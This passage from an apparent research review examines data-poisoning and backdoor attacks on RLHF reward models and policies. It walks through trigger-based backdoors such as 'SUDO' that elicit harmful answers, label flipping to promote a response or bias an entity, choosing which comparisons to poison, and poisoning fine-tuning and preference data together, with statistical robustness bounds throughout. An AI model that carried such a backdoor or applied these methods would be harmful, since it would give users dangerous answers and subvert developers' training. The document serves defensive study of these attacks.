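In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied capacity in finer steps. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes a model's original weights and trains only a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,384 adjustable numbers, compared with more than a million in the full matrix.

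Liang and colleagues trained a large version of BERT on six yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a trigger to some training examples and gave those examples the same label. On most tasks, low-rank training resisted this backdoor better than training all the weights, by up to 30%. When they raised the rank from 4 to 512, performance on clean data stayed stable but resistance to the backdoor fell, as the capacity view predicts.

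Random label flips had the opposite effect. Low-rank models lost more accuracy than high-rank ones, and on the film reviews the damage was worst below a rank of about 16. A high-rank model may be able to fit scattered errors as individual exceptions, while a low-rank one has to compromise between true and false labels. Extra capacity therefore does not make a model more vulnerable to every kind of corruption.

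The learning rate was ten times higher for low ranks than for high ranks and full training, so the differences in both results may not be due to rank alone. The models were also classifiers, which can respond to a trigger without the interaction that a reward model needs.

### An older bound from linear regression

Long before anyone trained a reward model, statisticians knew that extra parameters can reduce robustness. Linear regression predicts a numerical outcome as a weighted sum of k inputs, using n observations to estimate the k weights. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives a general upper limit on the breakdown point. The limit applies to every equivariant estimator, meaning one for which adding a known weighted sum of the inputs to all the outcomes changes the estimated weights by exactly the weights in that sum.

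When the inputs have no special pattern, the limit becomes

(⌊(n − k)/2⌋ + 1) / n

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For 100 observations, this gives:

| Weights to estimate | Highest possible breakdown point |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 90 | 6% |
| 100 | 1% |

When there are 90 weights, any 89 observations have a weighted sum of the inputs that equals zero on all of them. Adding a million times this sum to every outcome would leave those 89 observations unchanged, so they fit the true weights and wildly different ones equally well. Only the other 11 observations can rule out the wrong weights, and corrupting 6 of them is enough to make any equivariant estimator fail.

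*Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) gives a nearly identical formula for estimating the mean of data with many coordinates, and notes that the limit is far below one half when there are about as many coordinates as observations. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) proves a limit for adversaries who add observations to a regression instead of altering them. Both cite a 1987 textbook by Rousseeuw and Leroy for the version with altered observations.

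A reward model has far more parameters than training comparisons, but this does not imply that its tolerance for corruption is close to zero. The proof of that limit requires an adversary who can change an outcome by any amount, and a preference label has only two possible values. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, and Davies and Gather show that no such limit holds for logistic regression. Even an estimator that always returns zero meets the equivariance condition, and it never breaks down.

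They also describe a more sensible estimator, which penalises large scores. With k input features, its breakdown point is 1 − k/n, or 90% for 10 features and 100 observations. But if 89% of the labels were reversed, the estimate would stay finite and probably point in the wrong direction. For data with two possible labels, the breakdown point is therefore a poor guide to whether the learned order is correct.

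The reasoning behind the regression limit is still relevant, because as a model gains parameters, fewer observations may bear on some of them. In the worked example with the trigger, 42,318 of the 42,530 comparisons contain no information about b, so the attacker's 212 comparisons alone determine it.

### Larger models are not consistently easier to poison

The evidence does not show that larger models need less poison, as they should if capacity determined how much an attack needs. Rando and Tramèr found reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters about equally vulnerable. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues, in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Baumgärtner and colleagues found the smaller of two reward models less biased on one dataset and equally biased on the other.

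Manoj and Blum's theorems do not predict that size should matter in this way. A capacity of one is enough for one backdoor, and a capacity of 1,000 allows 1,000 backdoors without reducing the number of poisoned examples that any of them needs. The number that guarantees success in their theorem actually rises with the VC dimension. If every language model in these experiments has enough room for a simple trigger, we could learn little from differences in size about whether capacity is necessary.

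Learning a backdoor does seem to require little capacity. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor with LoRA at every rank from 1 to 64. It also learned it when the researchers trained all of its weights, but in most of those runs the backdoor disappeared later in training. Changing the training algorithm had a larger effect. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, the model never learned this backdoor, even though its capacity was the same.

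Puri and Prakash found another case in which models with nearly the same number of parameters responded very differently to the same false data. They trained reward models, and the language models these were built from, on the same 1,000 comparisons with the same LoRA settings. The reward models preferred harmful advice in more than 87% of test pairs. After DPO, the Llama language model did so in 67% to 71% of pairs and the Qwen one in about 30%, up from roughly a quarter for both before training. The measures are not identical, because a reward model gives each response a score while a language model gives it a probability.

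Some attacks need no spare capacity. Wu and colleagues achieved their 0.3% result without a trigger, by promoting or demoting a response that already appeared in ordinary comparisons. To succeed, the attack had to change the model's predictions about those comparisons, so it falls outside Manoj and Blum's theorems, which concern attacks that leave every ordinary prediction intact. A plain Bradley–Terry ranking has no unused parameters, but an attacker can still misplace a single item by corrupting 0.1% of the compared pairs, as the example with 1,000 items showed.

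## The view that guarantees need a limit on how far the reward can move

A guarantee that a method tolerates a certain share of corruption is useful only if corruption below that share does little damage. Theorists can guarantee this because their assumptions limit how far the estimate can move. They assume that each comparison has a limited effect, that the scores or parameters have a maximum size, and that honest data constrain the estimate in every direction that matters. On this view, the thresholds do not carry over to neural reward models because nothing comparable limits how far the reward can move.

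### Large shifts below the breakdown point

The breakdown point gives no information about how far a smaller share of corruption can move an estimate. For that, statisticians use the maximum-bias curve:

b(ε) = the greatest distance an adversary who controls a share ε of the data can move the estimate

The curve reaches infinity at the breakdown point. It is the counterpart of Goibert and colleagues' breakdown function, which takes a distance and gives the share of corruption needed to reach it.

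Two medians with the same breakdown point can have very different curves. The numbers from 1 to 100 have a median of 50.5, and replacing the two smallest with huge values raises it only to 52.5. A set of 51 zeros and 49 hundreds has a median of 0, but replacing two of the zeros with hundreds moves it to 100. An adversary must replace about half of the values to move either median arbitrarily far, but replacing 2% is enough to move the second across the whole range of the honest data.

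An attacker on a reward model also needs only a finite shift. In the two-parameter example, a shift of 2.20 reversed the safer response's lead of 1.10.

### How logistic regression breaks down

Statisticians understand well how logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model, fails when outliers are added. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* that adding outliers to a dataset never sends the maximum likelihood estimate to infinity. But a few outliers can drive the weights on the inputs to zero, so the inputs no longer affect the predictions.

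For example, suppose a model has one input x and one weight w, and predicts an outcome of 1 with probability σ(wx). With 40 records, a weight of zero gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the total loss is 40 × log 2, or about 27.7. In 39 honest records, a higher x makes an outcome of 1 more likely. The other record is an outlier with x = −1,000 and an outcome of 1. For a positive w, the outlier alone adds a loss of at least 1,000w, so any weight above 0.028 fits worse overall than a weight of zero, however well it fits the other 39 records. Moving the outlier further out pushes the fitted weight closer to zero.

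With k inputs and a constant term, 2k outliers are enough to make the model fail on any dataset, so the share of outliers needed shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Croux and colleagues added a single outlier to 39 medical records with two inputs. As they moved it away from the other records, the share of records the model classified correctly fell close to 50%, no better than guessing. This failure is easy to miss because the standard errors do not become extremely large, as they do when an estimate goes to infinity.

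The theorem requires the two outcomes to overlap in the honest data, so that no set of weights separates them perfectly. An adversary who replaces honest records instead of adding false ones can remove the overlap, and the estimate then goes to infinity.

The most damaging outliers have extreme inputs as well as the wrong outcome. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot create such inputs, and limiting the size of the features prevents even an attacker who writes new text from creating them. But wrong outcomes alone can still make the maximum likelihood estimate misleading, as Victoria-Feser (2002) found in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*.

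### A guarantee for linear rewards

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, come closest to a ranking-style guarantee for RLHF. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

The feature vector φ(x, y) has length at most 1, and the weight vector θ has length at most √d. The analysis covers sequences of actions, the simplest case being a single response to a prompt. The adversary sees all the data and may then alter the features, the labels or both in up to a fraction ε of the comparisons.

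Their method replaces ordinary maximum likelihood with a trimmed version, which fits only the 1 − ε of the data that agree best with the model. It works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into three parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate how much the features of the two responses differ in each direction, with a technique that resists outliers. Rescale the second part so that the differences are about equally large in every direction.
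3. Filter out records whose rescaled features are extreme.
4. Starting from θ = 0, calculate the probability that the current weights give to each recorded preference. Set aside the share ε with the lowest probabilities.
5. Refit θ to the remaining records, keeping its length within the limit. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the fit improves by less than ε².
6. Train a policy on the third part with the fitted reward, using a reinforcement learning algorithm that also resists corruption.

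With 10,000 comparisons in the second part and ε = 0.5%, each round sets aside 50 of them. The developer has to choose ε without knowing how much of the data is false.

The guarantee depends on coverage, which measures how well clean data constrain the reward in every direction. For a direction v of length 1, take the difference between the two responses' features along v, square it, and average over clean comparisons. The coverage ξ is the smallest value this average takes in any direction. If ξ is at least 5ε and there are enough comparisons, then with high probability

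distance between the fitted θ and the true θ ≤ C · ε/ξ

Because the features are bounded, corrupted records can pull the estimate away with a force at most proportional to ε. Once the estimate has moved a distance D, clean records pull it back with a force of at least about ξ · D. The ratio arises because these forces balance when D is proportional to ε/ξ.

Bounded scores matter because the slope of the logistic function affects how strongly clean comparisons correct an error. This slope is 0.25 when two responses have equal scores and about 0.007 when their scores differ by 5, so clean comparisons with a large score difference do little to correct it. As a result, C grows exponentially with the maximum size allowed for the features.

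The next table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens, using C = 10 and a reward range of 1 for illustration. Setting C to 10 is generous to the method because, for features of length 1, ε = 0.5% and a 5% chance of failure, the known factors in C already come to more than 100, and the theorem leaves a further constant unspecified.

| Coverage ξ | Bound at ε = 0.5% | Bound at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
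| 0.5 | 10% of the reward range | 100% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 200% |
| 0.1 | 50% | Theorem does not apply |
| 0.05 | 100% | Theorem does not apply |
| 0.025 | 200% | Theorem does not apply |
| 0.01 | Theorem does not apply | Theorem does not apply |

A bound of 100% or more is no protection, since it permits any reward in the range.

Good coverage is also hard to achieve with many features. Two feature lists of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so their squared difference is at most 4. This total is split among d perpendicular directions, so the weakest one has coverage of at most 4/d. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 represents a text with 4,096 features. A linear reward on those features would have coverage below 0.001, and the condition ξ ≥ 5ε would then limit ε to about 0.02%, or 8 false comparisons in a dataset of 42,530.

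Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack used 212. The provable tolerance is no higher than the poison rates in the experiments, as with the efficient ranking algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, whose proof covers at most 0.8% corruption. The theorem does not show that an attack above its limit would succeed.

Mandal and colleagues also study weaker kinds of coverage, including one that requires clean data to vary enough only in the directions that matter to a good policy. The bound on the policy's lost reward is then proportional to the fourth root of ε when ε is small, or to its square root under a further condition. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.5% gives about 0.27 or 0.07, compared with 0.005 for a bound proportional to ε. These bounds apply to the average reward over the prompts the policy is expected to face. If none of those prompts contains a trigger, the policy can satisfy the bound and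 still fail whenever someone types one.

Mandal and colleagues have run only preliminary tests of their method, in a simulated grid world with a linear reward. They leave nonlinear rewards and language models to future work.

### Why clean data do not cover a trigger

In the two-parameter example, ordinary comparisons contain no information about b, the effect of the trigger. If no honest annotator has written "SUDO", the clean data have no coverage in that direction, so ξ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee at any poison rate.

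Coverage in this direction cannot exceed the share of clean comparisons that contain the trigger. At ε = 0.5%, the condition ξ ≥ 5ε therefore requires the trigger to appear in at least 2.5% of clean comparisons, or about 1,060 in a dataset of this size. This is more than the 425 needed to restore an honest majority in the earlier calculation, because the theorem covers any alteration of the data, not just this attack.

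The coverage condition thus explains the same failure as the local poison rate, but it also applies where counting records is difficult. Only the differences between responses constrain the reward, so even many honest comparisons containing a word may provide little coverage, for example if the two responses in each pair are nearly identical.

### What confines a neural reward model

Mandal and colleagues fix the features in advance and cap the length of θ. Developers of neural reward models usually train the features as well, and the loss itself does not limit the scores. A flexible network can often rank every training comparison as labelled, as Wu and colleagues' network did on product reviews. Such data are separable, so they lack the overlap that Croux and colleagues require.

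On separable data, no finite set of scores minimizes the loss. If the model scores the response labelled as preferred 1 point above the other, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. A lead of 2 points reduces the loss to 0.13, and a lead of 10 reduces it to 0.00005. A larger lead always lowers the loss, whether the comparison is honest or poisoned.

In practice, developers limit the weights by stopping training early, often after a few passes through the data, and many also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. But limiting the overall change in the weights does little to limit the change in reward at an input the attacker chooses. With 4,096 features, a change of length 1 in θ could move each weight by 1/64, which might hardly affect any response. It could also move only the trigger's weight, by 1, which would give the attacker the full effect.

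In a network with many layers, the limits are looser still because the effects of the layers multiply. If each of 10 layers can enlarge a difference between two inputs by a factor of 1.5, the whole network can enlarge it by a factor of about 58. The weights imply a maximum reward for inputs of limited size, but it is usually far too high to guarantee which of two responses will score higher.

A strict cap on the reward would limit how far a poisoned reward model can score the harmful response above the safer one, but it would not prevent that reversal. A cap that lets the safer response lead by 1.10 also lets the harmful one lead by 1.10. The view therefore explains targeted attacks through the lack of coverage, while unbounded scores mainly explain how large the resulting error can become.

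### The penalty on the policy limits something else

RLHF's penalty on drift from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, does not answer this objection. Developers apply the penalty only after they have trained the reward model, so it cannot limit how far the reward moves. It determines how strongly the policy responds to that reward.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response a probability of 1% and a safe one 99%, and a poisoned reward model scores the harmful one higher by 1. The best policy multiplies the odds of the harmful response by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the probability of the harmful response rises to only 2.7%. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000 and the probability exceeds 99%. For any fixed β, a large enough error in the reward can make the harmful response likely.

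Developers who monitor the average drift might not notice the harmful change. In the second case, the drift on the prompt with the trigger is about 4.6 on the usual logarithmic scale. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, this adds less than 0.00005 to the average. A very large β would prevent the change, but it would also prevent the policy from learning much from honest feedback.

### Results that do limit an attacker

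Some theorems do not assume coverage in every direction but still limit what an attacker can do. Manoj and Blum, whose concept of memorization capacity supports the capacity view, also prove a result about linear classifiers. They assume that some classifier separates the clean data with a margin γ, that the trigger moves an input by no more than γ, and that the learner limits the weight vector's length to 1/γ.

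The learner has to score every example labelled positive at least 1 and every example labelled negative at most −1. If the attacker adds the trigger to a copy of a negative example and labels the copy positive, the two scores must differ by at least 2, although the inputs are at most γ apart. This requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the limit. The training data will not usually contain both versions of the same example, so the full theorem needs enough clean and poisoned examples for the conflict to appear across the dataset. No weight vector within the limit can then fit all of the data.

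This result lets the learner detect an attack but does not produce a clean model. It is also hard to apply to preference data. Honest annotators disagree, so a limited reward model will fail to fit some comparisons even when nobody has tampered with them. A short word like "SUDO" may also move a network's internal representation of a prompt by much more than the margin.

Two other analyses concern how many labels an attacker must flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies DPO with a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of each response's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In the coffee-stain example, the true label pulled on the score difference with a force of 0.18, and the reversed label pulled the other way with a force of 0.82. A flip removes the first pull and adds the second, for a total change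 of 1. With the logistic loss, this total is the same whatever the current scores are. In a log-linear policy, each flip therefore changes the slope of the loss by a fixed vector of length at most 2β.

Let the attacker aim for a particular policy, and let G be the strength with which the clean data pull away from it. The flips have to cancel this pull, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) of them. If G = 20 and β = 0.1, for example, at least 100 flips are necessary. The paper also gives a stricter condition that takes the directions of the flips into account. No attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

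G² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1))

B is the largest effect of any single flip, and μ is the greatest similarity between the directions of two flips, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (parallel). Suppose G is 10 times B. If μ = 0, the attacker needs at least 100 flips, because unrelated effects add up slowly. The minimum falls to 21 at μ = 0.2 and to 10 at μ = 1. This pattern is consistent with Wu and colleagues' explanation for their 0.3% result, since flips on near-copies of a response push in almost the same direction.

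The condition has serious weaknesses for a real dataset. A single pair of near-identical comparisons brings μ close to 1, even if all the others are unrelated. The condition also rules out only one target policy at a time, while an attacker with a trigger might accept any of the many policies that respond to it. For policies that are not log-linear, the effect of a flip generally changes during training, so the argument fails.

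The paper's experiments used small samples from the Stanford Human Preferences data. In one, the researchers flipped 7 of 50 labels to define a target policy, then showed that their algorithms could find the same 7 flips. These tests show that the method works, but not how few flips would bias a full-sized reward model.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, instead start with an attack that already works and ask how many of its label flips are unnecessary. They first consider a reward model with n fixed features, in which training adjusts only the weights. Label flips affect this model only through their combined effect on the n features. Suppose that in three comparisons the two responses differ only in the same single feature, by 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the first two labels then has the same effect as flipping the third,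 so the attacker can flip one label instead of two.

They derive a lower limit on the cost. Let vᵢ be the part of the change to comparison i's label that the features can register. Then

minimum number of flips ≥ (sum of all vᵢ²) / (largest |vᵢ|)

If vᵢ is 0.1 for 1,000 comparisons and zero for the rest, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The calculation allows fractional changes to a label, as if many people had judged each pair. It also assumes that the attacker knows the features and that the developer's training finds the best possible fit.

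If the features stay fixed during training, adding new ones while keeping the old ones never reduces the corruption needed to reach the same target reward, and can increase it. This conflicts with a simple form of the capacity view. When training can change the features, the theoretical minimum may be far lower. In the worst case, the attacker's changes have to satisfy one equation instead of n. Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic to describe real training, because training would have to produce features that happen to suit the attacker.

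They tested their method on three language models, training all the weights with DPO. They started from Wang and colleagues' attack, which flips 5% of labels to encourage longer answers.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips | Flip rate after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8% to 13% | 4.3% to 4.6% |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | 160,800 | 20% to 30% | 3.5% to 4.0% |

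On the Anthropic data, the attack that used less poisoned data was also weaker. Answers from the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, grew by 27% on average instead of 55%. On a third dataset, with fewer training comparisons than features, the method did not reduce the amount of poisoned data needed. The reductions on the other datasets are far too small to explain a successful attack at a 0.3% poison rate. They also apply to an attacker who wants to reproduce one particular reward function, whereas Wu and colleagues only needed to move a single response.

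### Rare but genuine preferences

Tight limits have a cost, because they also prevent a reward model from learning exceptions that people really do want. The two-parameter example makes the trade-off exact. Suppose ordinary comparisons fix a at 1.10, and the developer adds a penalty of (λ/2)b² to the total loss. An attacker inserts k comparisons with the trigger, all favouring the harmful response. To reverse the order, b has to fall below −1.10. At that point each false comparison pulls with a force of 0.5 and the penalty pulls back with a force of 1.10λ, so the attacker needs

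k > 2.2λ

With λ = 100, the attack needs more than 220 comparisons, however large the rest of the dataset is.

Now suppose that people prefer prose to a table three times in four, but always prefer the table when the prompt mentions a spreadsheet. By the same calculation, the reward model will keep favouring prose for spreadsheet prompts if it has 220 or fewer honest comparisons about them. The penalty depends only on the size of b, so it suppresses a true exception as much as a false one.

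Trimming has a similar drawback, since honest exceptions are among the records the model considers improbable. For logistic regression, Croux and colleagues instead propose giving no weight to any record with unusual inputs. They point out that little is lost when such a record agrees with the fitted model, because it hardly affects the estimate. In their simulation, the method stayed almost unbiased after they added 11 bad outliers to 100 records. But a genuine exception has unusual inputs and disagrees with the model, just like the outliers the method is meant to remove.

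This matters more if genuine exceptions are common. Manoj and Blum cite research suggesting that a large part of real data is unusual examples, which a model has to memorise to do well on new data. If preferences follow the same pattern, a limit strict enough to stop a few hundred poisoned comparisons would also remove much of what developers hope to learn from human feedback.

Better coverage avoids this trade-off. A few thousand honest comparisons about spreadsheets would teach the reward model the exception and make it harder for an attacker to reverse. Developers can collect such data for subjects they know are important, and could then apply strict limits only where they have little verified data. Those limits would apply to a secret trigger, but also to any genuine preference that nobody had thought to check.

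## The view that the gap is overstated because poison must survive policy training

A sceptic would dispute the assumption behind all the explanations so far, that language models are as easy to corrupt as the lowest poison rates suggest. The 0.3% and 0.5% figures are for reward models, which are an intermediate step in training the policy that users talk to. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about ten times as much data to plant their backdoor in the policy. If small amounts of poison rarely reach the policy, the gap between the two fields is smaller than it looks.

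### Obstacles between the reward model and the policy

With PPO, an attacker who corrupts comparisons has no direct access to the last stage of training, in which the policy learns from its own responses. A harmful response can earn a high reward only if the policy happens to write one.

This makes learning slow at first. Suppose the policy answers a triggered prompt harmfully with probability p, and the poisoned reward model scores harmful answers higher than safe ones by Δ. If training adjusts the log-odds of a harmful answer, the slope of the average reward is

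p(1 − p)Δ

The slope is 0.25Δ at p = 50% but about 0.01Δ at p = 1%, so the same reward changes the policy about 25 times more slowly at 1%. A model that developers have already fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests starts with a low p, where the reward changes the policy slowly.

The policy also has few chances to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt. If it writes one response per prompt and p is 1%, 212 triggered prompts produce about two harmful answers in a full pass through the data, while 2,100 produce about 21. Rando and Tramèr give this as one reason why more poison helps the attack. The other is that more poison makes the reward model more confident in its false judgement, which increases Δ.

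The trigger must also appear in the prompts used for policy training. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the prompts from the comparison data, as Anthropic's researchers had suggested. If developers used fresh prompts, "SUDO" would never appear during reinforcement learning, and the reward model's backdoor could not affect the policy. Attacks without a trigger do not have this requirement.

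### A universal backdoor at 5%

Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train policies with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters against their poisoned 7B reward models. They then generated answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. They deleted the trigger before a clean reward model scored the answers, so only the answer could affect the score.

For both sizes, the backdoor appeared at a poison rate of 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons, and grew stronger at 10%. One test question was whether it would be best to run over a person blocking a car. With the trigger, the policies trained at a 4% rate still objected or avoided the question, but both policies trained at 10% answered yes. Answers to ordinary prompts stayed about as harmless as before.

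The attack worked with only 3% poison in two cases. In one, the researchers ran PPO for two passes instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. In the other, they poisoned only prompts about murder, and the backdoor spread little to other harmful topics. The same poison had affected the reward models on other topics too, so policy training seems to have narrowed the effect as well as weakened it.

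Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF may be inherently robust to small amounts of poison, but their set-up favoured the attacker. The poisoned conversations were also in the initial fine-tuning data, which taught the model to imitate harmful answers after the trigger. They report that the attack works without poisoning the fine-tuning data. The pipeline was also fragile, and even the unpoisoned policies often answered harmful prompts with little more than "Sorry, what?" A poisoning threshold measured on such policies may not hold for better ones.

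### Learning a preference without acting on it

DPO does not need exploration because it learns directly from the recorded responses. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the loss gives each response in a comparison a one-half probability of being preferred. A false label therefore has the same initial weight however likely the policy is to write the preferred response.

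The sceptic can still point to the DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, published in October 2026. The researchers wanted a model to criticise AI whenever a prompt touched on it, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response included this criticism and the rejected one gave similar information without it. These pairs made up 10% of the training data.

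| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the model favours the attacker's response, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI where the model criticises AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

The researchers suggest that DPO's focus on relative preference may be the cause. Suppose a model gives answers critical of AI 1% of the time, neutral answers like the rejected ones 10% of the time, and other answers 89% of the time. Training could change these shares to 2%, 0.1% and 97.9%. Critical answers would then outnumber neutral ones by 20 to 1, but only one answer in 50 would criticise AI.

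The preference may also reflect memorisation, because the researchers measured it only on pairs the models had trained on. They also ran each configuration only once. Even so, an attacker who supplied a tenth of the data gained little, especially with Qwen.

### Policies that small amounts of poison did change

Other policies were much easier to corrupt. Wu and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model they had poisoned to promote one randomly chosen response. Without the attack, the policy chose this response less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of the labels flipped and to 99% with 5% flipped. These figures come from a single run on the dataset whose many repeated responses had made the reward model easy to poison.

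Baumgärtner and colleagues found that policy training can amplify a bias. They trained an 11-billion-parameter policy with three rounds of Best-of-N for each of their 24 combinations of dataset, entity and tone. Eighteen attacks succeeded, meaning that the share of answers that mentioned the entity in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10%. When the goal was praise, ten of the 12 policies mentioned the entity favourably in at least 95% of their answers, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. Criticism was harder to induce, and in five cases it appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

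The amplification comes from choosing the best of 32 samples. If a policy mentions Coca-Cola with probability q, the chance that at least one sample does so is

1 − (1 − q)³²

For q = 1%, this is about 28%. If the reward model always picks a reply with the brand name, and the policy learns to imitate its choices exactly, one round raises the rate from 1% to 28% and a second raises it to nearly 100%. If the policy never mentions the brand, there are no such replies to pick, and the rate stays at zero.

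Real reward models are less consistent. A reply that beats one ordinary answer 83% of the time still has to beat up to 31 of them at once. In the experiments, every attack succeeded if the policy mentioned the entity in the right tone in more than 5.3% of samples before the first round. All but one of the successful attacks also had a reward model that preferred the poisoned reply to the reply people had chosen at least 82.8% of the time.

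Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned the policy's fine-tuning data as well as the reward model. Poisoned replies made up 2.3% of the fine-tuning examples for one dataset and 5.1% for the other. They expect that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would succeed mainly with entities the clean policy already mentions often. Their results therefore show how strongly policy training can amplify a bias, but not that a poisoned reward model alone can start one.

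### Choosing which comparisons to poison

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with DPO on the same data. When they poisoned comparisons at random, they too needed to poison 4% to 5% of them. To choose the comparisons more carefully, they then trained a clean policy, measured how strongly it favoured the preferred response in each pair, and poisoned the pairs where that preference was strongest.

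The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poison rate | Random comparisons | Selected comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, 0.5% of selected poison did as much damage as 4% of random poison. The comparison is imprecise, because the rating for random poison fell by half a point between 4% and 5%, when adding poison should not have lowered it. The effect took several passes to develop. After two passes, selected poison at 0.5% scored 2.09, only slightly above the 1.99 for random poison. On another model, Mistral 7B, 0.5% had only a weak effect and the attack needed about 1%.

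Selecting which comparisons to poison also requires much more of the attacker, who must see the whole dataset and train a clean copy of the target model. An annotator who sees only a small part of the data could not do this. Comparisons selected for one model also do not transfer well to another. Llama 2's most useful comparisons had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, and Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

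Rando and Tramèr had tried something similar, poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, but it did not help. In a longer version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two separate stages of learning make carefully chosen poison less effective, but they did not test this.

### Why the results disagree

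| Study | Policy training | What the attacker wants | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | RLHF | One chosen response | 1% | 93% success |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Best-of-N, with poisoned fine-tuning data | One entity in one tone | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Harmful answers about murder, after a trigger | 3% | Succeeds |
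| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Any harmful answer, after a trigger | 5% | Succeeds |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, selected poison | Any harmful answer, after a trigger | 0.5% to 1% | Succeeds after several passes |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, random poison | Any harmful answer, after a trigger | 4% to 5% | Succeeds |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO | Criticism of AI, on prompts about AI | 10% | 30% and 7% success |

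Part of the disagreement arises because some attacks have broader targets than others. With random or simple poison, promoting one response took the least poison, producing harmful answers on a single topic took more, and producing harmful answers of every kind took the most. The attack by Dutta and colleagues, which they tested mainly with DPO, fits this pattern. It worked at 1% poison, but it was meant to produce harmful answers only to violent requests from users who sounded angry.

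Criticism of AI is a narrow target, so breadth cannot explain the weak result there. The policy's behavior before the attack also matters. Both models in that experiment almost never produced such criticism unprompted, and the training method had no step that would multiply the rare cases. Best-of-N has such a step, and it also drew 32 samples for each prompt over three rounds, which gave the reward model far more opportunities to influence the policy than a single pass of PPO.

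Reusing prompts matters only for attacks with a trigger, and only when the policy learns from new responses. DPO always trains on the attacker's prompts, because they are part of the comparisons. A developer who runs PPO can choose other prompts, and the 5% threshold does not measure how much poison an attacker would then need.

### Poison in more than one stage

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) tests what happens when an attacker corrupts both the fine-tuning examples and the preference comparisons. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and used the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" as the trigger. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 refusals. Replacing 90 of these (2%) with harmful answers after the trigger made the fine-tuned models comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests.

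Clean preference training then brought this rate close to zero, with either PPO or DPO. Poisoning only the reward model also failed with PPO, even at a rate of 5%. But when the researchers combined the two, the backdoor survived in the larger models, though they describe the smallest model as resistant.

This fits the exploration problem well. The poisoned fine-tuning examples teach the policy to write harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then only has to reward them. Poisoning only one stage is not enough, because a clean reward model would train the behaviour away and an unpoisoned policy would rarely show it. The need to poison both may also explain why the 5% attack failed here but worked for Rando and Tramèr, whose main experiments had poison in both stages. Their statement that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data is harder to reconcile with the new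 result.

DPO was easier to poison. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, corrupting 1.5% of the comparisons gave 92.8% success, and corrupting 2% gave 100%, without any poisoned fine-tuning data. These rates are well below the 4% to 5% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed with random poison, but the two studies used different models, triggers and measures of success, so the cause of the difference is unclear. When 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) were also poisoned, corrupting 1% of the comparisons was enough for 100% success.

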